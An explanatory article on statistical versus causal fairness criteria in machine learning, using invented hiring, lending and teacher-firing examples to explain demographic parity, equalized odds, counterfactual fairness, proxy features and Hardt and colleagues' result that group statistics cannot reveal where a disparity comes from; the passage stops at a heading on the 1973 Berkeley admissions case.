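# Statistical and causal fairness criteria, and features shaped by sensitive attributes

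## Sensitive attributes, group statistics and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness studies how automated decisions treat people of different races, sexes, religions or other social groups, and how to find and correct unjustifiable differences. Banks use statistical models to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for judging whether a model is fair. Most compare rates between groups, such as the shares of women and men whom a model recommends for interview. A smaller set, which took shape around 2017, compares the actual decision with the one the model would have made if the person's race or sex had been different.

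Statistical and causal fairness criteria differ most in how they treat features influenced by race or sex. For example, a person's sex can influence what they study, and a hiring model may then use their degree subject. Critics of rate comparisons argue that they fail to detect this influence. Critics of the causal conditions doubt that anyone can say what the same person would have been like with a different race or sex. Judging these claims requires some terms from statistics and causal theory, most of which can be explained with one invented hiring example.

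### The example

A firm has records of its past employees' gender, degree subject and entrance test score, and the rating, good or poor, that a manager gave them after a year. An analyst uses the records to fit a model that estimates the rating from degree subject and test score. The firm then runs the model on new applicants and interviews those whose model score reaches a cut-off.

Gender is the *sensitive attribute*, A, here, a characteristic that should have limited or no influence on the decision. Degree subject and test score are *features*, X. The manager's rating is the *label*, Y, the outcome the analyst trains the model to predict. The model's output is the *prediction*, Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for people at or above the cut-off.

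Analysts have to choose the sensitive attributes before computing any statistics. The textbook chapter *Classification* ties this choice to categories that have historically been grounds for unjustified bad treatment, and United States law lists race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among them. The label also needs care because it records what managers thought of people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) warn in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the outcome in the training data may carry historical bias. If managers marked women down, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly also reproduces that bias.

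### Three comparisons between groups

Suppose the firm checks the model on 200 past employees whose ratings it already has.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Good rating, at or above the cut-off | 30 | 45 |
| Good rating, below the cut-off | 10 | 15 |
| Poor rating, at or above the cut-off | 15 | 10 |
| Poor rating, below the cut-off | 45 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

*Demographic parity* holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the attribute, so that groups pass the cut-off at equal rates:

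P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

Among the women, 30 + 15 = 45 percent pass, compared with 55 percent of the men, so the model does not meet the criterion. A looser version requires the lower rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one, which some authors link to a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. The model meets this version, since 45/55 is about 0.82.

*Equalized odds* compares only people with the same label:

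P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Among employees with good ratings, 30 of 40 women and 45 of 60 men pass, which is 75 percent in both groups. Among those with poor ratings, 15 of 60 women and 10 of 40 men pass, or 25 percent in both. Equalized odds therefore holds exactly.

*Predictive parity* turns the condition round and compares people with the same prediction:

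P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = man), for ŷ = 1 and for ŷ = 0

Of the 45 women who pass, 30 had good ratings (67 percent), compared with 45 of the 55 men who pass (82 percent). Below the cut-off, 10 of 55 women and 15 of 45 men had good ratings, so the criterion fails both above and below the cut-off. Its general form, for scores with many values, is called *sufficiency*. It requires that group membership add no information about the label once the score is known.

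*Classification* proves that when groups differ in their rate of positive labels, no two of these criteria can hold together, except in special cases such as an error-free or uninformative model. Here the rate is 40 percent for women and 60 percent for men.

All three are *statistical criteria*, also called *observational criteria*. Anyone with the eight counts in the table can check them without knowing how the model works or why more men than women received good ratings.

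### Leaving gender out of the inputs

The firm might point out that its model does not use gender. Kusner and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the standard that a procedure is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the sensitive attribute. But the remaining features can contain much the same information as that attribute.

Features that each correlate only slightly with a sensitive attribute can together reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing gender, but a browsing history contains hundreds. If each feature follows a normal distribution in each group, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, one feature allows a correct guess about 54 percent of the time, and a hundred independent ones about 84 percent. When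 a model that relied on gender is retrained without it, the model tends to learn nearly the same function from such features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) likewise calls blindness to the attribute a naive route to equal treatment, because other variables encode it indirectly.

Omitting the sensitive attribute can even create a disparity. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts accident rates from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, let preference for red be X = A + U and the accident rate be Y = U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A regression on both X and A can subtract A from X to recover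 U, so its prediction does not depend on race. A regression on X alone cannot separate the two reasons for liking red. If A and U are independent and have equal variance, its slope is one half, and a driver with A = 1 gets a predicted accident rate half a unit above that of an equally aggressive driver with A = 0.

In medicine, the right medication sometimes differs by race because race correlates with underlying causal factors. Ignoring race, or forcing prescriptions to be unrelated to it, may therefore harm patients.

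### Causal graphs and structural equations

A model can depend on gender without taking it as an input, and a causal graph helps trace how. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. In the hiring example, arrows run from gender to degree subject and test score, and from degree subject to test score. Degree subject and test score both have arrows to the prediction and to the manager's rating. Gender may also have an arrow to the rating, if managers judged men and women differently.

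Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow only allows for a direct influence, so leaving an arrow out is the stronger claim. The firm can safely omit the arrow from gender to prediction because it knows which inputs the model takes. Omitting the arrow from gender to rating would assume that gender has no direct influence on its managers' ratings, which data alone cannot in general confirm.

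*Structural equations* fill in the graph. Each one gives the value of a variable from its direct causes and from a background factor U, which stands for everything outside the graph. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let D be 1 for engineering and 0 for humanities. With invented numbers, the equations for degree subject D, test score T and model score S might be:

D = 1 if U_D < 0.3 + 0.4A, otherwise 0

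T = 60 + 10D + 4(1 − A) + U_T

S = T + 5D, with an interview if S is at least 75

U_D is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, U_T averages zero, and both are independent of gender and of each other. So 30 percent of women and 70 percent of men study engineering. An engineering degree adds ten points to the test score. Among people with the same degree, women score four points higher on average, for example because the test has a verbal section. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) describes a hiring model of the same form, in which sex and family background influence qualifications, and all three influence who gets the job. It adds that a realistic analysis would need a separate model for each type of job and company.

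Degree subject is a *mediator* in these equations because it lies on a causal path from gender to the outcome. A *confounder* influences both the attribute and the outcome. Nothing in an applicant's working life causes their gender, so a confounder in this example has to affect the mix of men and women in the firm's files. Suppose half the applications arrive through a network of former army officers, mostly men with long experience of leading teams. This recruitment channel makes an application more likely to come from a man, and it separately raises the applicant's later rating. Men would then earn better ratings on average even if gender itself had no effect.

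### Interventions

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, whereas observation finds people who already have that value. The intervention written do(D = 1) replaces the equation for D with "D = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. If every applicant took an engineering degree, the average test score would be 74 for women and 70 for men, compared with the actual average of 67 for both.

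When a confounder is present, setting the sensitive attribute gives a different result from observing it. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that decides which teachers a school district should fire. The sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year at a low level, and the confounder is the neighbourhood, which affects both the level of the class and the firing decision. The system fires 5.8 percent of teachers with low-level classes and 5.8 percent of teachers with high-level classes, so demographic parity holds. But in rich neighbourhoods it fires a quarter of the teachers with low-level classes. Such classes are rare there, so these firings have little effect on the overall rate. If an intervention gives every teacher a low-level class, the firing rate is 13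 percent, compared with about 4.4 percent if every teacher is given a high-level class.

No one can assign genders to applicants in this way, but a firm can intervene on what the hiring committee believes. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* considers committees that receive no clue to an applicant's sex, or a clue that is false, fixed or randomized. These interventions isolate the committee's own response to sex and do not change any earlier effect of sex on the applicant's education.

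### A counterfactual for one applicant

A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to a particular person if one thing had been different. Suppose an applicant called Maria has a humanities degree and scored 70 on the test. The model also gives her a score of 70, and she doesn't get an interview. Would she have got one if she were a man? To answer such questions, Kusner and colleagues follow the standard three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction.

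1. Infer her background factors from what the firm observed. Her test score gives 70 = 60 + 0 + 4 + U_T, so U_T = 6. Her degree shows only that U_D lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1.
2. Change the attribute. Set A = 1 and keep the background factors as they are.
3. Recompute everything downstream. A man studies engineering if U_D is below 0.7, and given what the firm knows of Maria, the chance of that is 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent. In that case the test score is 60 + 10 + 0 + 6 = 76, the model score is 81, and the interview follows. Otherwise both scores are 66 and there is no interview.

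The answer is a probability because the data do not fully determine Maria's background factors. It differs from the result of switching the gender entry in her file, which changes nothing because the model does not use gender. Counterfactual fairness requires the probabilities of each prediction to stay the same under the three-step change, and this model violates it.

The result depends entirely on the equations, and nobody can check it by observing both versions of Maria's life. Kusner and colleagues describe specifying the equations as a strong assumption.

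### Correlated with the attribute, or affected by it

A feature is *correlated* with gender if its values tend to differ between women and men in the data. It is an *affected feature* if gender influences it, directly or through other variables, which makes it a descendant of gender in the causal graph. Degree subject is both, so the two ideas are easy to confuse, but a feature can have either property without the other.

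Persistence can be correlated with gender even if gender doesn't affect it. Suppose half of all women and half of all men in a profession are unusually persistent. A firm is known for treating women badly, so every man applies but only the persistent women do. All the women but only half the men in the applicant pool are then persistent, purely because of selection into the pool. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, raise the same concern about law school data. They point out that some men who applied might have been put off before taking the admission test if they had been born female.

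Age can also correlate with gender without being caused by it. In Plečko and Bareinboim's hypothetical start-up, a hidden factor influences both the gender and the age of applicants, so the two correlate, but changing an applicant's gender would not change their age. Race is harder to classify. If race is a trait separate from a family's education and neighbourhood, then a child's race at birth correlates with those circumstances without having caused them. But Fawkes and colleagues note that most social scientists regard race as bound up with such circumstances, and on that view it is unclear what should stay the same when race changes.

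In the hiring example, gender affects the test score but is not correlated with it. Men gain on average through engineering, women gain the same amount on the verbal section, and both groups average 67. The correlation is therefore exactly zero, though the two distributions differ slightly in shape. Yet Maria's score of 70 would have been 76 or 66 had she been a man. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) describes a medical case with the same structure. A contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also reduces the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancies, which promote it.

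Exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by chance, and much causal research rules it out by an assumption called *faithfulness*. Fawkes and colleagues report the usual defence of this assumption, which is that for common families of distributions almost no choice of parameters produces exact cancellation. They also report the objection that sometimes one effect exists to offset another, as in biological systems or policy decisions. An employer makes such a decision by adding a verbal section to a test to close a gender gap in scores. An analyst who then screens features by their correlation with gender would discard persistence and keep the test score, whereas screening by the causal graph would do the reverse.

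## What group-parity criteria require of a decision and what they allow

Critics regard it as a flaw that an analyst can check group criteria without looking at a single feature. Their argument, which Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, condense into one sentence, has five steps:

1. Group criteria constrain only the sensitive attribute, the label and the prediction.
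2. They therefore place no condition on which features produce the prediction.
3. The attribute often affects the features that help to predict the label.
4. A learner that maximises accuracy under such a criterion will use those features.
5. So the attribute still influences decisions that meet the criterion.

Step 1 is true by definition. The other steps need qualifying, and the conclusion holds in some cases but not in all.

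### What the criteria leave open

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and called statistical criteria *oblivious*. They deliberately left the features out because outsiders often can't see a score's inputs or formula, and because judging individual features takes subjective interpretation or causal assumptions. Demographic parity requires even less information, since it doesn't use the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

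Hardt and colleagues note that demographic parity allows an employer to hire qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it hires from both at the same rate. This can happen without ill intent when the employer has little data on one of the groups. Equalized odds rules out this case if the label records who is qualified, but neither criterion considers how the model reached its predictions. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* observes that most methods judge the fairness of outcomes rather than of the decision process, and *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) reports that researchers still rarely measure how much each feature contributes to a model's bias.

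But step 2 is too strong if it means that features can influence the decision in any way whatsoever. In the hiring example, 30 percent of women and 70 percent of men have engineering degrees. Suppose the firm selects on degree subject alone, interviewing a share p of the engineers and a share q of the humanities graduates. The interview rate is 0.3p + 0.7q for women and 0.7p + 0.3q for men. The two rates are equal only if p = q, so demographic parity prevents the firm from using degree subject by itself.

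The firm could also consider a language certificate, which 70 percent of women and 30 percent of men hold, independently of their degree. If it interviews only engineers who hold the certificate, it interviews 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of women and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of men. Demographic parity holds exactly, although both features differ sharply by gender. The criterion limits the combined effect of features correlated with gender, but their differences can cancel.

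Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove how tight the limit becomes when a model has to meet demographic parity and equalized odds together. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates between the groups. Let ρ be the larger of two other gaps, one in the selection rate among people with positive labels (the true positive rate, TPR) and one among people with negative labels (the false positive rate, FPR). If p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of positive labels, then in each group g

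ε + ρ ≥ |p_a − p_b| × |TPR_g − FPR_g|

The last factor measures how well the decision separates positive from negative labels. For the hiring model in the earlier table, the right-hand side is (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.1. The two groups' selection rates differ by 0.1 and their error rates are equal, so the model is exactly at the limit. The firm can narrow the gap in interviews only by predicting less well or by accepting unequal error rates.

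When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its decisions carry no information about that outcome. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical mortgage example in which 10 percent of younger applicants and 33 percent of older ones repay on time. In both age groups, the model preselects 30 percent of those who will repay and 30 percent of those who won't, so it satisfies both criteria but identifies repayers no better than a lottery would.

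### Whether an accurate learner uses affected features

How often the sensitive attribute affects useful features differs between datasets and has to be determined empirically. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* retells an example that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gave in 2015. Suppose teachers steer bright students from a minority towards mathematics and bright students from the majority towards finance. If the minority is small, an employer who looks for finance students will find most of the bright students in both groups combined. Degree subject is then a useful feature that group membership has shaped. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) makes the more general point that a proxy for the sensitive attribute may also contain information needed for accurate classification.

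Hardt and colleagues prove a result that supports step 4. Let R be the best possible estimate of the label from all features and the attribute A, with no fairness condition. For any oblivious criterion and any measure of error, at least one of the best predictors that meet the criterion uses only R and A. The proof takes any predictor that meets the criterion and, before applying it to a person, swaps that person's features for those of a random person with the same R and A. Both people have the same chance of a positive label, so the swap leaves the joint distribution of attribute, label and prediction unchanged, and therefore error and fairness too. A learner can thus first use every feature that improves R, then meet the criterion by adjusting the decision for each group.

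*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* compares lending policies using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. The scores draw on features such as a person's number of bank accounts, which Hardt, Price and Srebro say could interact with culture, and hence race, in unfair ways. The lender in their example profits from borrowers with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everybody earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. *Equal opportunity*, which equalizes approval rates only among people who would not default, earned 92.8 percent. Equalized odds earned 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. The policies differed only in their cut-offs, so meeting the criteria did not require removing any feature from the scores.

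Step 4 has exceptions. An affected feature improves R only if it adds information that the other features don't provide. If managers' ratings depended on test scores alone, a model that already uses test scores would gain nothing from degree subject. The result also assumes that the decision-maker may treat groups differently. A firm that must not use gender in its decisions can't set a cut-off for each gender, so it has to meet the criterion by reweighting or dropping features.

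### Equal rates with unequal chances

A model that uses an affected feature may correct for the attribute's influence, so step 5 does not follow automatically. The correction fails in the following invented example. Groups A and B each have 100 members, 50 of whom are able. Able people normally score 80 on a test, and the others score 60. But 25 able members of group B went to poor schools because of their group membership, and they scored 50. An employer hires the top 25 scorers from each group and draws lots among people with equal scores.

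| | People | Score | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, able | 50 | 80 | 1 in 2 |
| Group A, others | 50 | 60 | None |
| Group B, able, good schools | 25 | 80 | Certain |
| Group B, able, poor schools | 25 | 50 | None |
| Group B, others | 50 | 60 | None |

The employer hires 25 percent of each group, so demographic parity holds. If the label records ability, equalized odds also holds, because the employer hires half of the able people in each group and none of the others. So does predictive parity, because in each group everyone hired is able, as are 25 of the 75 people rejected. Yet the 25 able people from poor schools have no chance of a job, although in group A they would have scored 80 and had a one-in-two chance.

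Being in group B lowers the chances of 25 people by 50 percentage points. It raises the chances of the 25 able people from good schools by the same amount, since they face less competition than they would in group A. The other 50 have no chance in either group. The average effect of membership is therefore zero, so measuring the average causal effect instead of comparing rates would not reveal the loss to the first 25.

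Without the parity rule, 75 people with a score of 80 would draw lots for 50 jobs, and the hiring rates would be 33 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. The rule closes that gap by giving more jobs to members of group B who went to good schools, but it does nothing for the people whom the poor schools held back.

The result is different if membership affects all members equally. Suppose being in group B lowers each member's score by ten points, so that its able members score 70 and the others 50. If the employer hires the top 25 from each group, every able person has a one-in-two chance of being hired, and membership makes no difference to anyone's prospects. Demographic parity can therefore remove the attribute's influence when the attribute shifts all members' scores by the same amount, even though the test score is still an affected feature. It can fail to do so when some members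 lose more points than others.

An auditor might look for the harm in the original example by making more comparisons, such as between average scores, which are 70 in group A and 62.5 in group B. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of such comparisons is enough in general. Each criterion in their basic theorem compares the average of some function of the features between two groups. If the groups' feature distributions differ at all, some other criterion fails even when every criterion on the list holds. A sufficiently rich infinite list can show that a score has the same distribution in both groups, but this concerns only the score, not the features behind it.

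The theorem is less damaging to group criteria than it may sound, because any difference between the groups' data counts as a failed criterion, even a harmless one. Well-chosen comparisons can also cover most of the difference. In data on American criminal defendants scored by a risk tool called COMPAS, Smola and Smola found that the difference remaining after two comparisons was too small to measure. Their framework does not cover causal criteria.

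### Labels that already contain the bias

Equalized odds can also miss bias in the labels, because it takes them as given. Suppose two groups of 100 employees perform equally well, with 50 good performers in each, but biased raters give good labels to 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that copies the labels perfectly selects everyone with a good label and nobody with a poor one in both groups, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. It still selects 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, which reproduces the raters' whole gap.

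An auditor can see the problem only with a better label. Suppose the raters gave good labels to ten poor performers in the first group and withheld them from ten good performers in the second. Measured against actual performance, the model selects all the good performers and 20 percent of the poor performers in the first group, but only 80 percent of the good performers and none of the poor performers in the second. It therefore violates equalized odds.

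A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues present as an advantage because the criterion then rewards accuracy. This is reasonable when the label records something like whether a borrower repaid. When the labels are biased ratings, however, the criterion rewards a model for repeating the raters' judgements. Because the groups' shares of good labels differ, only an error-free model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, as Smola and Smola prove. An employer who required both would therefore need a model that reproduced the biased ratings exactly.

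An imperfect model can still reproduce a gap in the labels almost unchanged. The Adult dataset contains American census records labeled by whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates a demographic parity gap of 0.180 in these data and 0.178 in a fitted model. The model therefore preserved the difference in income, but this does not show that the income labels are wrong. In other cases, training adds a disparity that the labels do not contain.

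Demographic parity would flag the biased ratings because it compares 60 percent with 40 percent directly. It would also flag this gap if the ratings were accurate and the groups performed differently. Someone has to examine how the raters worked to tell these situations apart. Hardt and colleagues advise looking closely at how the label was defined and collected. They treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate and do not accept a pass as proof of fairness.

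### Selecting features with a parity penalty

A criterion permits affected features, but it doesn't select them. The learner does that, and an analyst can change how it does so. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, build a model by adding features and penalise each candidate feature for the unfairness it brings. The method picks the feature that gives the highest value of

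accuracy − weight × unfairness

Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one. Unfairness is one of six statistical measures, and the analyst chooses the weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding degree subject to the hiring model would give an AUC of 0.74 and a demographic parity gap of 0.10, while adding the result of a practical exercise would give 0.72 and 0.03. If the gap has a weight of zero, the method picks degree subject. If the weight is one, it compares 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64 with 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69 and picks the practical exercise. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.29.

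Belitz and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, one of them simulated, with three types of classifier and five weights from 0 to 4. As the weight rose, unfairness fell for most combinations of measure and classifier, and the method chose sensitive and unfair features less often. Belitz and colleagues also report that accuracy fell along with unfairness, generally in proportion, because the models had less information. In the few combinations where unfairness was low from the start, raising the weight changed neither unfairness nor accuracy.

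Enforcing parity strongly enough can produce a model that selects almost no one. Ur Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022), in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, searched for the features that minimise the demographic parity gap between women and men. Their search repeatedly recombined promising feature sets and always kept gender among the features. The table gives their results on the Adult data before and after feature selection. The F1 score combines the share of high earners a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.

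| Model | Features kept | Parity gap | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 of 14 | 0.108 → 0.009 | 80% → 76% | 0.47 → 0.12 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2 of 14 | 0.177 → 0.0007 | 87% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.001 |
| Support vector machine | 6 of 14 | 0.02 → 0.0003 | 79% → 76% | 0.26 → 0.0004 |

About 76 percent of people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76 percent of the time. A modest drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a model finds far fewer high earners. Judging by its figures, logistic regression found more than a third of the high earners before selection and only about 7 percent afterwards. The other two models found almost none. The groups' rates were nearly equal because both were close to zero.

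This search optimized only for parity, so it is an extreme case. In a second experiment, Ur Rehman and colleagues optimized for both parity and a high F1 score. They found a range of compromises in which the F1 score fell as the gap between groups narrowed.

In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) tested a milder penalty. Their software automatically searches for a complete prediction method, including which records and features to use. They gave predictive performance 80 percent of the weight in the search and fairness 20 percent. They rewarded the search for finding people with positive labels, to stop it from achieving fairness by rejecting everybody. Compared with a search for performance alone, this search improved fairness by 14.5 percent and reduced predictive performance by 9.4 percent, averaged over three datasets and several measures.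 The selected models used 14.8 percent fewer features.

Those models did not reliably leave out the sensitive attributes. In data on credit card customers, the sensitive attributes were sex, education and marital status, and their share of the selected features rose from about 13 to 18 percent in the best model of each run. A penalty on group gaps discourages using a feature only when the feature widens the gap, and a sensitive attribute can help a model narrow it.

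Removing features can also increase group differences. In the experiments in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), total measured unfairness fell fairly steadily as models received more features, never including the sensitive one.

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that selecting features by a combined score for accuracy and fairness can't explain how those features relate causally to the sensitive attribute, and they select features by causal tests instead. The school example supports their objection. When the employer hires the top 25 of each group, the gap is zero on all three criteria, so the method would keep the test score however heavily it penalized the gap. If the employer drew lots among all 75 top scorers regardless of group, the gap would be 17 percentage points, and a heavy penalty could make the method drop the score. Without the score, the employer would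 have to fill the 50 jobs by lot from all 200 people. Everyone, including the able people from poor schools, would have a one-in-four chance, and about half of those hired would not be able.

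## Why group statistics cannot show where a disparity comes from

An auditor who sees the features as well as the group rates may still be unable to tell where a disparity comes from. Hardt and colleagues proved this by describing two ways a lender's data could arise, one that looks like discrimination and one that doesn't, and choosing the numbers so that both produce exactly the same data.

### Two lenders with identical data

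In both scenarios, A is an applicant's group, 1 or −1, and half the applicants are in each group. The label Y is 1 for applicants who repay and −1 for applicants who default.

In the record scenario, group membership affects both the language people speak at home and whether they repay, and repayment affects the applicant's financial record F. The record differs between the groups only because repayment does. Since one group repays more often, a lender can predict repayment better by combining the record with group membership, or with home language as a stand-in for it, than by using the record alone. Hardt and colleagues compare using group membership in this way to profiling.

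In the wealth scenario, the arrows form a single chain from group to wealth W to repayment. Once the lender knows an applicant's wealth, also knowing their group doesn't help predict repayment. The most accurate score is wealth itself, and using it doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

In the record scenario, 88 percent of group 1 and 12 percent of group −1 repay. The record is F = Y + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance one. Before the lender sees the record, an applicant's odds of repaying (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) are e^(2A). Seeing the record multiplies these odds by e^(2F), which gives e^(2(A + F)), so the best score is R = A + F.

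In the wealth scenario, wealth in group 1 is centred on 2 for 88 percent of members and on 0 for the other 12 percent. In group −1, it is centred on −2 for 88 percent and on 0 for the other 12 percent. Wealth is again normally distributed around each centre, with variance one. The odds of repaying are e^(2W), so the best score is R = W.

The two scenarios have the same joint distribution of group, score and label, because the distribution of scores within each group and the odds of repaying given the score are the same in both. In the record scenario, a member of group 1 has a score of 1 + 1 + noise if they repay and 1 − 1 + noise if they default. So 88 percent of the group's scores centre on 2 and 12 percent on 0, as wealth does in the other scenario. The same holds for group −1 with the signs reversed. In both scenarios, the odds of repaying given a score R are e^(2R), whichever group the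 applicant belongs to.

The best score that meets equalized odds is R − A in both scenarios. The results below are for a lender that approves everyone with a score above zero.

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 88% | 12% |
| Best score: repayers approved | 98% | 50% |
| Best score: defaulters approved | 50% | 2% |
| Adjusted score: repayers approved | 84% | 84% |
| Adjusted score: defaulters approved | 16% | 16% |

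Every figure is the same for both lenders, so every statistical criterion gives the same result for both. The best score satisfies sufficiency but violates equalized odds, and the reverse is true of the adjusted score.

But the adjustment means something different in each scenario. In the record scenario, subtracting A removes a bonus for belonging to group 1 and leaves the applicant's own record. In the wealth scenario, it sets a wealth cut-off of 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1. An applicant from group 1 with wealth of 0.5 is then refused a loan, while a poorer applicant from group −1, with wealth of −0.5, gets one. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

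Suppose the auditor also receives a file with both features in unlabelled columns, and the first column always equals the second plus A. Either the first column is wealth and someone computed the second by subtracting A, or the second is the financial record and someone computed the first by adding A. Both explanations fit the probabilities. An auditor who knows what the columns stand for can choose between them, but the data don't contain that information.

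The contrast between the lenders is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks the wealth gap results from discrimination may object to both lenders. The example is a problem for statistical criteria if an auditor wants to treat the two lenders differently.

### The theorem and its loophole

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turns the example into a general result. It calls a variable *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows *unresolved discrimination* if the attribute can influence it along a causal path that contains no resolving variable.

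"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" proves in Theorem 1 that no observational criterion can in general determine whether the most accurate predictor, or the most accurate predictor that meets equalized odds, shows unresolved discrimination. This holds even when the joint distribution of the attribute, the label and the features is known and the resolving variables have been specified.

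Suppose wealth is the resolving variable. In the wealth scenario, group membership (A) affects the best score only through wealth, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the record scenario, the best score combines A with the financial record, so A affects the score not only through wealth, and there is unresolved discrimination. If repayment is the resolving variable instead, the adjusted score has no unresolved discrimination in the record scenario, where A affects it only through repayment, but it does in the wealth scenario, where the lender subtracts A directly. Both scenarios have the same distribution, so a criterion that uses only that distribution must give the same answer in both and can't determine whether there is unresolved discrimination.

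The proof relies on exact cancellations. The wealth graph implies that group and repayment are independent among people with the same wealth, and the record graph implies that group and financial record are independent among people with the same label. Both statements hold in Hardt and colleagues' data, so each scenario contains an independence that its own graph doesn't require. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that rules out exact cancellations. Under faithfulness and the standard assumption that the data show every independence the graph implies, the possible graphs are those that imply exactly the independences found in the data. The two lenders' graphs imply different independences, so under these assumptions their data would differ.

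Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. In one of their examples, a developer makes a model subtract exactly what another variable added to a feature. If private schooling adds ten points to a test score and the model deducts ten points from private pupils' scores, schooling influences the prediction in two ways that cancel out.

Both cancellations in the lending example result from how the developer builds the score. Enforcing equalized odds makes the score independent of group among people with the same label. If the developer instead maximises accuracy, group is uninformative about repayment once the score is known, because any information it added could have been used to improve the score.

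This defence is strongest when an auditor sees only finished scores or processed features. With raw data, the lenders are easier to tell apart. The first lender's file would contain the record and the second's would contain wealth, and group would add no information about repayment only if wealth were known. But real samples are finite, so the auditor would still find it hard to distinguish exact independence from weak dependence.

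### Equal rates that hide an effect

Confounding can mislead an auditor without any exact design. In the teacher-firing example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the system fires 5.8 percent of teachers whether their classes start the year at a low or a high level. For 2,000 teachers, half of them in rich neighbourhoods and half in poor ones, the probabilities in the example give these counts:

| | Low-level classes | High-level classes |
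|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhoods | 8 of 800 fired (1%) | 4 of 200 fired (2%) |
| Rich neighbourhoods | 50 of 200 fired (25%) | 54 of 800 fired (6.75%) |
| All | 58 of 1,000 fired (5.8%) | 58 of 1,000 fired (5.8%) |

The overall rates weight each neighbourhood by how many teachers of that kind work there:

P(fired | low) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058

P(fired | high) = 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0675 = 0.058

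An intervention that assigned the same level of class to every teacher would leave the teachers where they are, so both neighbourhoods would get a weight of one half:

P(fired | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13

P(fired | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0675 ≈ 0.044

On average, a low-level class raises the risk of being fired by 8.6 percentage points. The whole increase comes from rich neighbourhoods, where it is about 18 points. In poor neighbourhoods, a low-level class lowers the risk by one point.

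A statistical comparison of teachers within each neighbourhood shows 25 percent against 6.75 percent, so Makhlouf and colleagues go too far when they conclude that any fairness measure based only on correlation will miss this bias. We cannot tell from the counts, however, whether comparing within neighbourhoods is right.

Suppose the district had assigned the classes first and then sent most teachers with high-level classes to schools in rich neighbourhoods. Location would then be a mediator, and changing a teacher's class would also change where they were likely to work. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the firing rate would be 5.8 percent under either intervention. The same counts can therefore be consistent with an overall effect of 8.6 percentage points or of zero, depending on whether location affects class assignment or class assignment affects location.

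### Berkeley admissions in 1973

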